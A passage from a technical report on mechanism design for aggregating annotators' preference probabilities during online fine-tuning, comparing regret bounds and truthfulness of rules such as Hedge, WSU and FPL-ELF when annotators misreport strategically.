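The provider's own loss is at most $\bar L^t$, because the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. The right-hand side therefore bounds the provider's regret. Since the rule is meant to make annotators report their true beliefs, the right-hand side also bounds the regret against those beliefs.

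The two terms pull in opposite directions. A small $\alpha$ makes the first term large because the provider takes a long time to find the best annotator. A large $\alpha$ makes the second term large because the provider overreacts to bad luck. The best compromise is

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}, \qquad R(T) \;\le\; 3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

The step size needs to be larger for a larger panel, which has more inaccurate annotators to downweight, and can be smaller for a longer run.

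The term $\alpha^2 T/8$ isn't needed, because $\ln(1-x)$ is never more than $-x$. Dropping it and choosing $\alpha = \sqrt{\ln N / T}$ gives a bound of $2\sqrt{T \ln N}$, about 6% lower than with the term (derived here). Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) get the same bound for a related rule in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*.

Both versions require the provider to know the number of rounds in advance. If the provider doesn't know, it can guess a number, restart with twice as many rounds when those run out, and keep doubling. This standard trick raises the regret only by a constant factor, as Freeman and colleagues note, but that factor matters when the bound is already loose.

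### How many rounds the guarantee needs

With 20 annotators and a year of weekly rounds, the formula gives $\alpha \approx 0.23$ and a total regret of at most 26.5, or about 0.51 per round. A provider that ignored its annotators and always used 0.5 would lose exactly 0.25 per round, so its regret per round couldn't exceed 0.25, about half the formula's bound. For a run of six rounds like Llama 3's, the formula sets $\alpha$ at 0.67, which is too large for the proof to apply.

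The table shows how the bound improves for 20 annotators (derived here). The last column is the corresponding bound for Hedge with honest reports.

| Rounds | Time if weekly | $\alpha$ | Bound per round | Hedge's bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1 year | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| 216 | 4 years | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 520 | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 5,400 | 104 years | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

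A faster loop with a five-hour cycle, like the one Cursor reports for its coding agent, would complete 5,400 rounds in about three years. But Cursor's loop learns from programmers' behaviour rather than from a fixed panel that reports probabilities.

Collecting more labels per round doesn't improve the bound, since the formula contains the number of rounds but not the number of pairs. A provider could split a week's pairs into smaller batches and update the weights after each batch. This helps only if the provider learns the outcomes of one batch before aggregating the next.

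The rule can perform much better than its guarantee. In Hao and Duan's synthetic experiment, one of the five annotators is far more accurate than the other four. Over 52 rounds with this panel, the bound is 0.37 per round, but the rule's actual regret would be about 0.10, compared with 0.28 for equal weights. The best annotator would finish with 85% of the weight (derived here). If the best annotator is only slightly better than the rest, the rule will take much longer to identify that annotator, but the provider also loses less in the meantime.

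### What truthfulness costs

Freeman and colleagues credit Kivinen and Warmuth with showing that Hedge's regret under squared error grows only with $\ln N$ if the provider averages the reports. It doesn't grow with the number of rounds at all. A short derivation gives the constant used in the table. At a learning rate of one half, $e^{-\eta(q-Y)^2}$ is a concave function of the prediction $q$ between 0 and 1. The provider's value of this function is therefore at least the weighted average of the annotators' values, which is $W_{t+1}/W_t$. Multiplying over all rounds gives

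$$e^{-\eta\,\text{(provider's loss)}} \;\ge\; \frac{W_{T+1}}{N} \;\ge\; \frac{e^{-\eta\,\text{(best annotator's loss)}}}{N}$$

so the regret is at most $\ln N/\eta = 2\ln N$. For 20 annotators this is 6.0, whether the loop runs for a year or a century. The truthful rule's bound for a single year is 26.5.

Hedge can use a large learning rate because its weights depend only on each annotator's total loss. The linear rule also penalises losses that vary between rounds. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an annotator with a loss of 0.25 in each of two rounds ends with a weight of 0.766, while one with a loss of 0 and then 0.48 ends with 0.760, despite the lower total (derived here). A small $\alpha$ makes misrankings like this rare, but the provider also learns more slowly.

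Freeman and colleagues leave open whether any truthful rule can do better on losses of this kind when annotators care about their share of the weight. The next section covers this harder case.

Enforcing truthfulness looks even less worthwhile given how little exaggeration under Hedge would add to the provider's regret. At a learning rate of one half, an annotator's best exaggeration is at most about 0.052. This adds at most 0.003 per round to the provider's expected regret against any one annotator whose beliefs are well calibrated. Over a year of weekly rounds, the limit on regret for 20 strategic annotators rises from 6.0 to about 6.1 (derived here). On these figures, a provider whose annotators want only weight would get a better guarantee from Hedge with mild exaggeration than from the rule that removes it.

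There are still reasons to prefer the truthful rule. Under Hedge, annotators have to work out how much to exaggerate, and some will get it wrong. An auditor can no longer assume that a report states what the annotator believes. The calculation above also fails if the best annotator is already overconfident. Finally, it is easier to tell annotators that honesty serves them best under the truthful rule, because there it is true.

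### Simulations and experiments

The only evidence on these rules from human forecasts comes from outside fine-tuning. Freeman and colleagues used predictions of American football games from a contest run by the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight. In one season 302 people predicted all 267 games, and in the next 375 did. The researchers drew small groups of these forecasters at random and compared several rules, including the same linear update with averaged reports. Hedge had the lowest regret. The linear update performed almost identically to a closely related truthful rule, which suggests that the related rule does considerably better than its bound. But every rule received the same forecasts, which people had made for a public leaderboard, so the comparison measures accuracy with fixed reports and can't show whether anyone would become more honest under a truthful rule.

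Hao and Duan's 2024 simulation used Reddit posts and pairs of summaries written by a language model. The researchers generated the synthetic annotators' preferences and the outcomes at random, so the text of the summaries did not affect which annotators were accurate. With five annotators, 100 rounds and 50 pairs per round, more accurate annotators ended up with larger weights. With 100 annotators, regret per round fell towards zero under the rule as the number of rounds grew, but not under averaging or the median. This agrees with the proof, but the researchers did not report whether the trained model wrote better summaries.

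The 2026 paper has two sets of experiments. In the synthetic set, Hao and Duan ran the panel of five described above for 500 rounds of 20 pairs each, and the best annotator's share rose above 0.9. Larger panels, with up to 25 annotators, took longer to converge. With 50 annotators, the rule had much lower regret than EM, Hedge or the median, and the regret of those three did not fall with more rounds.

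The result for Hedge is hard to reconcile with the theory. Hao and Duan gave both rules the same step size, which is about 0.083 for 50 annotators and 500 rounds. At that size, the factors by which the two rules multiply a weight never differ by more than 0.004. With 20 independent pairs per round, an annotator with a belief of 0.7 would do best under Hedge to report 0.7004 (derived here). The two regret curves should therefore nearly coincide. Hao and Duan don't explain how the simulated annotators misreported, and they prove only that honesty isn't optimal under Hedge, not that regret stays high. The gap between the curves probably arose because the simulated annotators misreported by much more than is optimal under Hedge.

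For the second set, Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify radio channels as busy or idle. The data covered about 500,000 transmissions on four channels from five software-controlled radios. The "workers" were sensors with different noise levels and biases, and the dataset included their beliefs about each channel. They ran 20 rounds in time order, each with 20,000 items for training and 5,000 for testing. They trained about 0.3 million added parameters, equal to 0.24% of the smallest model's 124 million.

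They compared their rule with EM, Hedge, the median, a Bayesian estimate of each worker's accuracy, and Liu and Etesami's 2025 weighted-majority scheme. Their rule had the highest win-rate at every model size, and the median came second, though the paper shows the win-rates only in charts. The rule also beat the median with 5, 15 and 25 workers, but it took longer to find the best workers in larger panels. For five workers and 20 rounds, the regret bound is 0.60 per round (derived here), so the theory can't explain the good result.

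No human annotators took part in any of these experiments. Radios have no motive to seek influence, so the researchers had to supply the strategic behaviour themselves. The experiments show what the rule does if workers behave as the theory predicts, but not whether people would behave that way. The task also had a correct one-word answer, which makes it more like classification than like judging which of two replies is more helpful.

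### New annotators

Panels change, and a newcomer may be better than the people already there. Hao and Duan consider a newcomer who starts with less weight than an existing annotator but has an expected loss that is lower by at least $\Delta$ in every round. In expected weight, the newcomer catches up within

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln(w_{\text{old}}/w_{\text{new}})}{\alpha\,\Delta} \right\rceil$$

rounds. Because of the logarithm, even a large head start doesn't last forever, and the limit is the same however the existing annotator earned it. With $\alpha = 0.23$ and a difference in loss of 0.1, a newcomer with half the weight catches up within about 31 rounds, and one with a tenth of the weight within about 102 (derived here). For a weekly loop these are long waits.

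The provider must also choose a starting weight for newcomers. Everybody in the original panel started at 1, and weights only fall. After 50 rounds with a loss of 0.1 each, a good annotator's weight is about 0.32, so a newcomer who starts at 1 has about three times as much influence (derived here). An annotator whose weight has fallen would then gain by leaving and returning under another name. Starting newcomers at the lowest current weight removes this incentive but leads to the waits described above. If the provider verified identities, it could start newcomers at a higher weight.

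### Unreliable outcomes

The rule rewards annotators for predicting what the provider records, which may differ from what happened. Hao and Duan study records that are wrong at random with probability $\epsilon$, in either direction. An annotator with belief $p$ then does best to report

$$(1-2\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon$$

This is slightly closer to 0.5 than the belief is, and differs from the belief by at most $\epsilon$. With 5% errors, a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.68. Someone who doesn't know the error rate would lose almost nothing by ignoring it.

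One-sided errors are more dangerous. Suppose customers always mark a flattering answer as better when it is, but also mark it as better in 30% of the cases where it is worse. An annotator who thinks the flattering answer has a 0.4 chance of being better expects customers to mark it as better with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, so 0.58 is their best report (derived here). The aggregate moves to the wrong side of 0.5, although nobody on the panel likes flattery and the rule is working as designed.

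The provider also has to tell annotators exactly what it will record. Suppose an annotator knows that 60% of customers prefer the first response. If the provider records the choice of one random customer, the best report is 0.6. If it records the majority choice of a thousand customers, the best report is close to 1. Training on these two reports would produce very different models, and an annotator who doesn't know what the provider will record can't tell which report is truthful.

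### Where a provider can check outcomes

Hao and Duan chose road traffic and radio channels because the facts in both become available after a delay. California's transport department releases its road-detector data to companies only later. A radio network can't observe in real time whether a licensed user is transmitting, but it can check afterwards by decoding the short messages receivers send to confirm that data arrived, or by looking up the transmission in a database.

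The provider may not need annotators at all, because by the end of a round it knows the correct label for every pair and could train on those labels instead of the reports. Waiting one round would give it a loss of zero, which no weighting rule can match. The reports are useful only if the model would be out of date by then, as it might be with traffic, or if the provider can check only some of the pairs.

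The second case is probably more common in language-model work. A provider might run tests on some programming answers, or pay a specialist to check a few medical ones. If it picks the pairs to check at random after the reports are in, an annotator's expected loss on the checked pairs equals their average loss over all pairs, so honest reporting is still the best strategy for an annotator who wants more weight (derived here). The weights are noisier because they are based on fewer outcomes. Checking only the pairs that are easy to check would be worse, because annotators could be careful with those and careless or strategic with the rest.

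Hao and Duan (2024) instead rely on customers' experience with the released model. A customer normally sees one response, so the provider would have to show some customers both responses from the original pair and ask which they prefer. This second set of preferences would come from people who may be careless or have motives of their own. On questions of tone, taste or politics, the provider has no other outcome to check annotators against. The rule then gives the most weight to annotators who predict the average customer well, and reduces the weight of those who accurately report what a minority wants.

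## Annotators who care about relative influence and plan ahead

In Hao and Duan's game, the aggregate depends on each annotator's share of the total weight. But the proof that their rule is truthful assumes that annotators care about their raw weight, not their share. An annotator who cares about share may misreport, because share also depends on how much weight other annotators lose. One who plans ahead has another reason to misreport, since a false report may benefit them several rounds later. Researchers have designed rules that remove these incentives, although the incentives are weak even under standard rules. Most of the proofs also assume that annotators can't influence which responses they will judge next.

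### From weight to share

Roughgarden and Schrijvers developed the raw-weight model with opinion pollsters in mind. FiveThirtyEight combined polls into election forecasts and also published ratings of the pollsters, and a pollster with a low rating could lose business. To show how absolute error rewards exaggeration, Roughgarden and Schrijvers describe two experts, one who gives an event a probability of 0.49 and another who gives it 1. The first does best by reporting 0, so a forecaster who trusts both equally receives reports of 0 and 1, although the two beliefs together clearly favour the event.

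This increases the loss of a forecaster who must name one outcome each round and measures errors by absolute loss. In a long run, the standard method's loss is at most about twice the best expert's when experts are honest, but can be four times the best expert's when they are selfish. Roughgarden and Schrijvers found a truthful scoring method that limits the multiple to about 3.4, and a randomised one that limits it to 2.62.

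Freeman and colleagues object to the raw-weight model because it treats every expert as better off when all the weights double, even though nobody's influence changes. In their model, experts want a larger share of the total weight, which is also the probability that the forecaster picks their report if it follows one expert at random.

The right model of annotators' goals depends on how the provider uses the weights. If the provider pays each annotator a fixed rate per unit of weight, annotators have a reason to want raw weight. If it divides a fixed budget in proportion to weight, or if influence is the only reward, they have a reason to want a larger share of the total weight.

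An example derived for this report shows how an annotator can increase her expected share of the total weight by misreporting her belief. Ines and Jack start with equal weights, and the provider multiplies each weight by one minus 0.4 times the squared error of that annotator's report. Jack reports a 0.9 probability that the first of two responses is better, while Ines believes the probability is 0.7. If she reports 0.7 and the first response proves better, her weight becomes 0.964 and Jack's 0.996, so she has 49.2% of the total. If the second proves better, her weight becomes 0.804 and Jack's 0.676, so she has 54.3%. Her expected share is therefore 50.73%, which she can raise to 50.74% by reporting about 0.67.

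She gains by hedging because extra weight is worth more to her when she has less of it. An extra 0.01 of weight adds 0.26 percentage points to her share if the first response proves better and 0.31 if the second does. She therefore accepts a slightly larger error in the first case to reduce her error in the second.

The same reasoning applies to every rule that scores annotators by squared error. Let $v_1$ be the benefit to an annotator of a small reduction in their loss if the first response proves better, and $v_0$ the benefit if the second does. Their best report $r$, given a belief of $p$, satisfies

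$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{v_1}{v_0}$$

Honesty is an annotator's best strategy only when the two benefits are equal (derived here). For an annotator who wants raw weight in the next round, both benefits equal the step size times the current weight, so the rule is truthful. The benefits differ for an annotator who wants a larger share of the total weight, so honesty is no longer the best strategy.

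In a larger panel, the colleagues' errors matter more than the annotator's own. If most of the panel is about to lose a lot of weight, each unit the annotator keeps will be a larger share of the remaining total. The next table gives Ines's best report when her belief is 0.7 and the step size is 0.4 (derived here).

| Colleagues, each with the same weight as Ines | Best report if they all report 0.9 | Best report if they all report 0.1 |
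|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 19 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

With one colleague, Ines moves her report towards 0.5 whatever the colleague reports. With nineteen, she moves it away from theirs, because her best chance of a large share of the influence is to be right when they are all wrong. Freeman et al. prove a similar result, that an expert who believes 0.5 should report more than 0.5 when at least two others report 0. With two colleagues and a step size of 0.4, the best report is about 0.53 (derived here).

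A step size of 0.4 is large, and a smaller one reduces the distortion. Hao and Duan's formula gives 0.23 for 20 annotators and a year of weekly rounds. With that step size, Ines's best report when her nineteen colleagues report 0.9 is 0.66 instead of 0.62 (derived here). The distortion also shrinks if each round contains many unrelated pairs, because one outcome then hardly changes anybody's weight.

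### A truthful rule for share

Freeman and colleagues built a truthful rule from a betting scheme. Each expert stakes part of their share on their forecast. Those who forecast better than the group's average win share from those who forecast worse, and the total stays the same. They call the rule Weighted-Score Update, or WSU. With $s_i^t$ for annotator $i$'s share in round $t$ and $L_i^t$ for their loss, it is

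$$s_i^{t+1} = s_i^t\Big(1 - \alpha\big(L_i^t - \textstyle\sum_j s_j^t L_j^t\big)\Big)$$

Everyone starts with an equal share. The sum over $j$ is the panel's average loss, weighted by share. Anyone whose loss equals the average keeps the same share, and the shares always add up to one, so the provider never has to divide by a total. That division made share-seekers misreport under the raw-weight rule.

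To see why honesty is best, separate the annotator's own loss from everyone else's:

$$s_i^{t+1} = s_i^t\Big(1 + \alpha\textstyle\sum_{j\neq i} s_j^t L_j^t\Big) - \alpha\, s_i^t(1-s_i^t)\, L_i^t$$

Annotator $i$ can't control the first term. The second is a constant times their loss, so $v_1$ and $v_0$ are equal. An honest report gives the lowest expected squared error, so it also gives the highest expected share in the next round, whatever the colleagues report. In the example with Jack, Ines expects a share of 50.40% if she reports 0.7 and 50.39% if she reports 0.67 (derived here).

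The step size $\alpha$ is the fraction of their share that each annotator stakes. Staking the whole share ($\alpha = 1$) would make the rule far too harsh. An annotator with a 5% share who is completely wrong while everyone else is exactly right would drop to 0.25% in one round. With $\alpha = 0.24$, they would drop only to about 3.9% (derived here).

The regret proof is shorter than the one for the raw-weight rule because it doesn't need to track a sum of weights. The best annotator starts with a share of $1/N$ and can't end with more than 1. If the provider did much worse than this annotator round after round, their share would have to grow past 1. Working this out gives

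$$R(T) \le \frac{\ln N}{\alpha} + \alpha T = 2\sqrt{T\ln N} \quad\text{for}\quad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}}$$

For 20 annotators and 52 rounds, this regret bound is 25.0, slightly less than the 26.5 from Hao and Duan's formula. So a provider can use a rule that is truthful for share without weakening its regret guarantee, at least when annotators care only about the next round.

The truthful rule WSU did almost exactly as well as the raw-weight update on FiveThirtyEight's football forecasts, but not as well as Hedge. The forecasters in this test were unusually committed, since only about 2% of the 15,702 participants in the 2018–19 season predicted every game.

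### Looking past the next round

Freeman and colleagues found that WSU isn't truthful for experts who care about later rounds, though the experts in their examples gained very little by misreporting. In WSU, an annotator's share $s$ grows or shrinks in proportion to $s(1-s)$, so the value of extra share depends on how much the annotator already has.

Suppose Ines and Jack start with half the influence each, $\alpha$ is 0.4, and Ines cares only about her share after 50 more rounds. She expects her loss to be 0.1 lower than Jack's in each of those rounds. If her belief in the current round is 0.7 and Jack reports 0.9, her best report is about 0.72. Compared with reporting 0.7, this raises her expected final share by only about two thousandths of a percentage point (derived here), so few annotators would bother to work it out.

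In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) asked whether a standard rule could work well enough when experts plan ahead, and studied a family of rules that includes Hedge. Experts in their model can place any value on being chosen in each later round, so an expert might want influence throughout, want it only at the end, or change priorities over time.

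They prove that if the learning rate $\eta$ is below a quarter, any report more than $4\eta$ from an expert's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that another report is better for the expert regardless of what the others report. The provider doesn't have to assume that experts find their best report, only that they avoid dominated ones. The learning rate in their regret bound is $\sqrt{\ln N/(10T)}$, so the possible distortion is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ and halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

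These limits are loose for a loop of realistic length. With 20 annotators and 52 rounds, the learning rate is 0.076 and the distortion can be up to 0.30. The regret bound, $2\sqrt{10\,T\ln N}$, is 79, but regret can't exceed 52. After four years (208 weeks), the allowed distortion would be about 0.15 (derived here).

Under Hedge, the distortion is at most about an eighth of the published limit. The benefit of a lower loss is proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the annotator's share in the later round they care about. A single outcome can change the annotator's total loss by at most 1 and each colleague's by at most 1 in the other direction. The ratio $v_1/v_0$ therefore lies between $e^{-2\eta}$ and $e^{2\eta}$, and reports further than about $\eta/2$ from the belief are dominated (derived here). If Ines, with nineteen colleagues at 0.9, thinks only of the next round, a learning rate of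 0.076 would lead her to report 0.694 instead of 0.7.

A tighter limit on distortion also gives a better regret bound. With averaged reports and a learning rate of at most one half, Hedge's regret relative to the reports is at most $\ln N/\eta$. A distortion of $\eta/2$ can change an annotator's squared error by at most $\eta$ per round, so regret relative to their beliefs is at most $\ln N/\eta + \eta T$. WSU has the same bound, with the same minimum of $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, but this one also holds for annotators who plan ahead (derived here).

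If the annotators' beliefs are well calibrated, the provider can do even better with a larger learning rate, because misreporting then raises an annotator's expected loss only by the square of the distortion. At a learning rate of one half, the distortion is at most 0.245, which adds at most 0.06 to the expected loss per round. Over a year of weekly updates, the provider's expected regret relative to any one of 20 annotators is at most 6.0 + 3.1 = 9.1, compared with WSU's bound of 25.0. WSU's bound is lower only after about 3,100 rounds, or 60 years (derived here).

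Frongillo and colleagues assume that experts have immutable beliefs, so nothing they see later changes their probabilities, and that each expert treats the others' reports as fixed in advance. A real annotator might report 0.9 this week because a colleague tends to copy confident reports next week. Frongillo and colleagues expect their result to hold when experts plan this way but haven't proved it. They also note that experts may waste effort looking for small gains instead of improving their forecasts, which is a reason for the provider to choose a low learning rate.

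### Random penalties

A provider may still want exact truthfulness. The known way to get it from annotators who plan ahead originated in work on forecasting contests with a single winner. Such contests reward exaggeration. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, an event has a true probability of 0.5, and Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob scores best if the event happens and Charlie scores best if it doesn't. If she reports 0 or 1 instead, she wins half the time. People act on this incentive. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, admitted to skewing his predictions.

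One remedy is to hold a lottery for each event, with better odds for better forecasts, and to choose the person who wins the most lotteries. Freeman and colleagues adapted this idea to repeated rounds and showed that their version was truthful for experts who plan ahead. In the football data, its regret seemed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, but they couldn't prove that it always would. It did worse than WSU, especially with many forecasters, so they expected WSU to be the better practical choice even for experts who plan ahead.

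Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, solved the problem with a modified lottery called FPL-ELF. It gives penalties instead of prizes. Before each new round, the provider goes through all the past rounds and does the following:

1. For each past round, it picks one annotator at random, with equal chances.
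2. It gives that annotator a penalty with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 L$, where $L$ is the annotator's loss in that round. Nobody else can receive a penalty for that round.
3. It adds up the penalties and selects the annotator with the fewest, breaking ties at random.

The provider can use the selected annotator's report, or it can average all the reports, weighting each by its annotator's chance of being selected. It can estimate these chances by repeating the draws many times.

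In the regret example, Ines, Jack and Karim had losses of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64 in the first round and 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36 in the second. If the provider picks Karim for the first round, he receives a penalty with probability 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66. Since it picks him a third of the time, his overall chance of a penalty is 22%. The other figures follow in the same way (derived here).

| | Chance of a penalty for round 1 | Chance of a penalty for round 2 | Share in round 3 |
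|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 16.8% | 17.0% | 34.9% |
| Jack | 17.4% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Karim | 22.0% | 19.7% | 31.0% |
| Nobody | 43.8% | 45.3% | |

An annotator's report affects only their own chance of a penalty in that round. A penalty never helps them, and it may prevent them from being selected if the totals are close. The chance of a penalty increases linearly with squared error, so reporting honestly minimises it.

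The provider picks only one annotator per round to prevent the effect that made Ines misreport under the raw-weight rule. If everyone could receive a penalty for the same round, avoiding one would help an annotator more when their colleagues were also wrong, and $v_1$ and $v_0$ would differ. Under FPL-ELF, an annotator's report matters only if the provider picks them, and then no colleague receives a penalty for that round. The provider also has to redraw all the old penalties each time, because otherwise annotators would know who was ahead and could adjust their risks.

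Komiyama and colleagues prove that the rule's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{TN}\log T$ if there are at least as many rounds as annotators. Among exactly truthful rules for annotators who plan ahead, it is the first whose regret per round is known to approach zero. But it leaves most of the available information unused, because it counts each past round against only one randomly chosen annotator. Its regret bound therefore grows with $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln N}$. By this report's calculation, that makes the bound about 2.6 times as large for 20 annotators and 4.7 times as large for 100, ignoring the extra $\log T$ factor and the unstated constant. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly truthful rule can avoid the $\sqrt{N}$, though they haven't proved it, and they believe that a better proof could remove the $\log T$ factor.

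The slow learning matters even for small panels. If the two rounds in the table alternate for 50 rounds, Ines ends with a share of roughly 43%, compared with 73% under the raw-weight rule with a step size of 0.2 (derived here). The next table compares the rules for 20 annotators and 52 weekly rounds. Its last three rows also cover annotators who care about any later round.

| Rule | What annotators want | Largest distortion | Limit on regret |
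|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-weight rule | Weight | 0 | 26.5 |
| WSU | Share in the next round | 0 | 25.0 |
| Hedge, learning rate 0.24 (derived here) | Share in any later rounds | 0.12 | 25.0 |
| Hedge, learning rate 0.5, calibrated beliefs (derived here) | Share in any later rounds | 0.24 | 9.1 on average |
| FPL-ELF | Share in any later rounds | 0 | Order of $\sqrt{TN}\log T$, constant not given |

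Some providers use several annotators each round. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) studies experts who want to be among the $m$ that a forecaster selects. The forecaster adds random noise to each expert's total loss and selects the $m$ experts with the lowest results. This avoids running WSU with every possible group treated as a single expert, which would mean tracking 15,504 groups when choosing five experts out of 20.

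With Laplace noise, whose extreme values are fairly common, experts who care about the next round have little to gain from misreporting. Gaussian noise doesn't meet the condition for this guarantee, because its tails thin out so quickly that the value of a slightly lower loss can depend heavily on how far behind the expert is.

### Beliefs about different rounds

The proof for FPL-ELF requires belief independence, which means an annotator must think that what happens in one round, including colleagues' reports, gives no information about any other round. The annotator may still think that colleagues' reports are related to the outcome of the same round, for instance because the colleagues are well informed.

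The raw-weight rule needs a similar assumption, which is doubtful in fine-tuning because customers' tastes persist. Colleagues' labelling habits probably persist too.

In the earlier example, Ines believes with probability 0.7 that customers like short answers, and she will predict their later choices well only if they do. Here, Jack is the only other annotator on the panel, and Ines wants the provider to select her after the next round. A penalty this round hurts her chances most when she expects to avoid one next round, because a second penalty would leave her behind Jack or level with him in any case. Avoiding a penalty this round therefore matters more to her if customers like short answers, and her best report rises from 0.7 to 0.706 (derived here).

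That distortion is tiny, partly because the lottery is random. But a provider that uses FPL-ELF accepts slow learning to get exact truthfulness, and it won't get that if annotators see a connection between rounds. In that case, Hedge may be the better choice because its distortion is small and known, although its proof also assumes that beliefs don't change.

### Delaying the effect of labels

A provider can also make planning ahead less attractive by waiting before it acts on reports. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) analyses this method for a learner who repeatedly faces the same strategic person. For example, if a seller is trying to learn what a regular customer will pay, the customer may refuse a price they would otherwise accept because they hope for a lower one later.

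The method works when people value later rewards less. Let $g$ be the discount factor, so that a reward one round later is worth $g$ times as much as the same reward now. One reason for discounting is that people may leave. An annotator with a 10% chance of leaving after each round has a discount factor of 0.9. If the provider ignores every report for $D$ rounds, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 in each round, then the most that a report can gain in all later rounds is

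$$g^D + g^{D+1} + g^{D+2} + \cdots = \frac{g^D}{1-g}$$

An annotator would never give up more than this amount in the current round to influence the future.

With $g = 0.9$ and a delay of 20 rounds, $g^D$ is 0.12 and the limit is 1.22. Since nobody can give up more than 1 in a single round, the delay guarantees nothing. The limit falls below 1 at 22 rounds and is 0.052 at 50 rounds.

This constrains the reports themselves only if the annotator immediately loses something by misreporting. Suppose the provider pays one unit minus the squared error for each round, with little delay. An annotator who reports $r$ instead of their belief $p$ then loses $(r-p)^2$ in expected pay, so the distortion $|r-p|$ can be at most the square root of the earlier limit (derived here).

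| Delay in rounds, with $g = 0.9$ | Most that an annotator would give up now | Largest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.22 | no limit |
| 50 | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| 79 | 0.0024 | 0.05 |

Even with a delay of 50 weeks, an annotator whose belief is 0.7 could still report 0.9. These are upper limits, and most annotators would have less to gain, but the required delays are long compared with the life of a typical model. The limits also assume that the annotator values a round of influence no more than a round of pay. Someone with a strong political reason to change the model might value influence ten times as much, which would make every limit in the middle column ten times as high.

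Delaying weight updates doesn't discourage false reports if annotators have no such immediate stake. The annotators in Hao and Duan's game care only about their future weight. If the provider delays every update by 50 rounds, the gain and loss from a false report both arrive 50 rounds later. Discounting shrinks them equally, so the annotator's best report doesn't change. For the delay to work, the provider would also have to pay annotators promptly for accuracy.

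If an annotator's patience depends on calendar time, updating the model every five hours instead of every week lengthens the delay the provider needs, because more rounds of possible influence fit into each week. A discount factor of 0.9 per week corresponds to 0.997 per five-hour cycle, so bringing the limit down to 0.052 would take a delay of about 2,800 cycles, or 83 weeks (derived here).

The problem is easier when the provider knows when annotators will leave. If annotators on a six-week vendor contract don't expect to be rehired and don't use the model themselves, the provider could wait until the contract ends to use their labels, which would leave them no later round to influence. But the provider would lose most of the benefit of online fine-tuning for those six weeks.

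Delaying updates reduces the incentive to misreport but slows learning, so the provider generally has to balance the two. The simplest way to add a delay is to run $D$ separate copies of the learning rule and let each handle every $D$th round. This can multiply regret by as much as $D$. Over a year of weekly rounds with a delay of 50, most copies would see only one round. Haghtalab and colleagues show that it is often more efficient to plan a whole batch of actions in advance and update only after collecting feedback on all of them. For pricing, the other party's patience then adds a term of order $1/(1-g)$ to the regret, up to logarithms, instead of multiplying it. If the learner doesn't know how patient the other party is, it can run several versions with different delays and keep only conclusions that are consistent with all of them.

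### When labels change the next question

The proofs for WSU, Hedge and FPL-ELF, like the one for the raw-weight rule, treat the sequence of questions as given. Komiyama and colleagues assume that all outcomes and beliefs are fixed before the first round, and Frongillo and colleagues fix the events and beliefs in advance. This is reasonable for football, where a forecast of one game doesn't affect which teams play next, but not for online fine-tuning.

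An annotator who cares only about her share can therefore have a reason to lie, even under a rule that makes honesty optimal for a fixed list of questions. Suppose Ines and Jack each have half the share under WSU with $\alpha = 0.24$, and they expect the same loss on the current pair if both are honest. Ines believes 0.6 but reports 0, which lowers her expected share by 2.2 percentage points. Her false report moves the model towards a technical style that she can judge better than Jack can. If her expected loss is 0.1 lower than his in each later round, she gains about 0.6 points per round. She regains the lost share after four rounds and has about 54% after ten, compared with 50% if the model hadn't changed (derived here).

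This is another form of the steering described earlier, except that Ines doesn't care which style the model uses and would steer it towards any kind of response on which she has an advantage. She has unusual power in this example because she supplies half of the aggregate on the only pair in the round. In a panel of 20 equally weighted annotators, the same false report would lower the aggregate by only 0.03, which probably wouldn't change the model enough to make the false report worthwhile for her. A group of annotators with the same specialism could have more success.

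The provider can weaken this incentive by basing the weights on a separate set of pairs from a frozen model. Annotators' labels can't change those pairs, so an annotator who cares only about their share of the weight can't gain by steering the model. But someone who judged the old model's responses well may judge the new model's less well, and the gap will probably widen as training continues.

A delay limits steering directly. The bound of Haghtalab and colleagues covers everything the learner does in response to a report, including its choice of the next question. In fine-tuning, the provider must therefore delay training as well as updates to the annotators' weights, because an updated model can write different responses even if those weights haven't changed. A training delay of 50 rounds would make the loop much more like offline training, and the provider would probably need many more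 labels.

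## Learning from one annotator per round

The rules in the last two sections need every annotator to report in every round. Many providers buy only one judgement per item, because a second opinion on a pair usually costs as much as a first opinion on a new one. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, each judged replies in their own conversations. Hao and Duan add that phone users have limited battery and network capacity, and that asking many of them about live traffic delays the next update. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) describes an agency that pays one forecaster, say, $1,000 to research an event, while the forecasters it doesn't hire never form a belief. A provider that pays a specialist to check a long legal answer is in a similar position.

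Each round, the provider picks one annotator, trains on that person's reports and later learns how far off they were, but learns nothing about the other annotators' errors. This is a bandit problem. The provider has to ask annotators who look worse from time to time, in case they are better. Even with honest annotators, the limited feedback raises the lowest achievable regret from order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ to order $\sqrt{TN}$. If the provider pays a fixed fee per request, annotators also want to be asked again.

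### Estimating losses from one report

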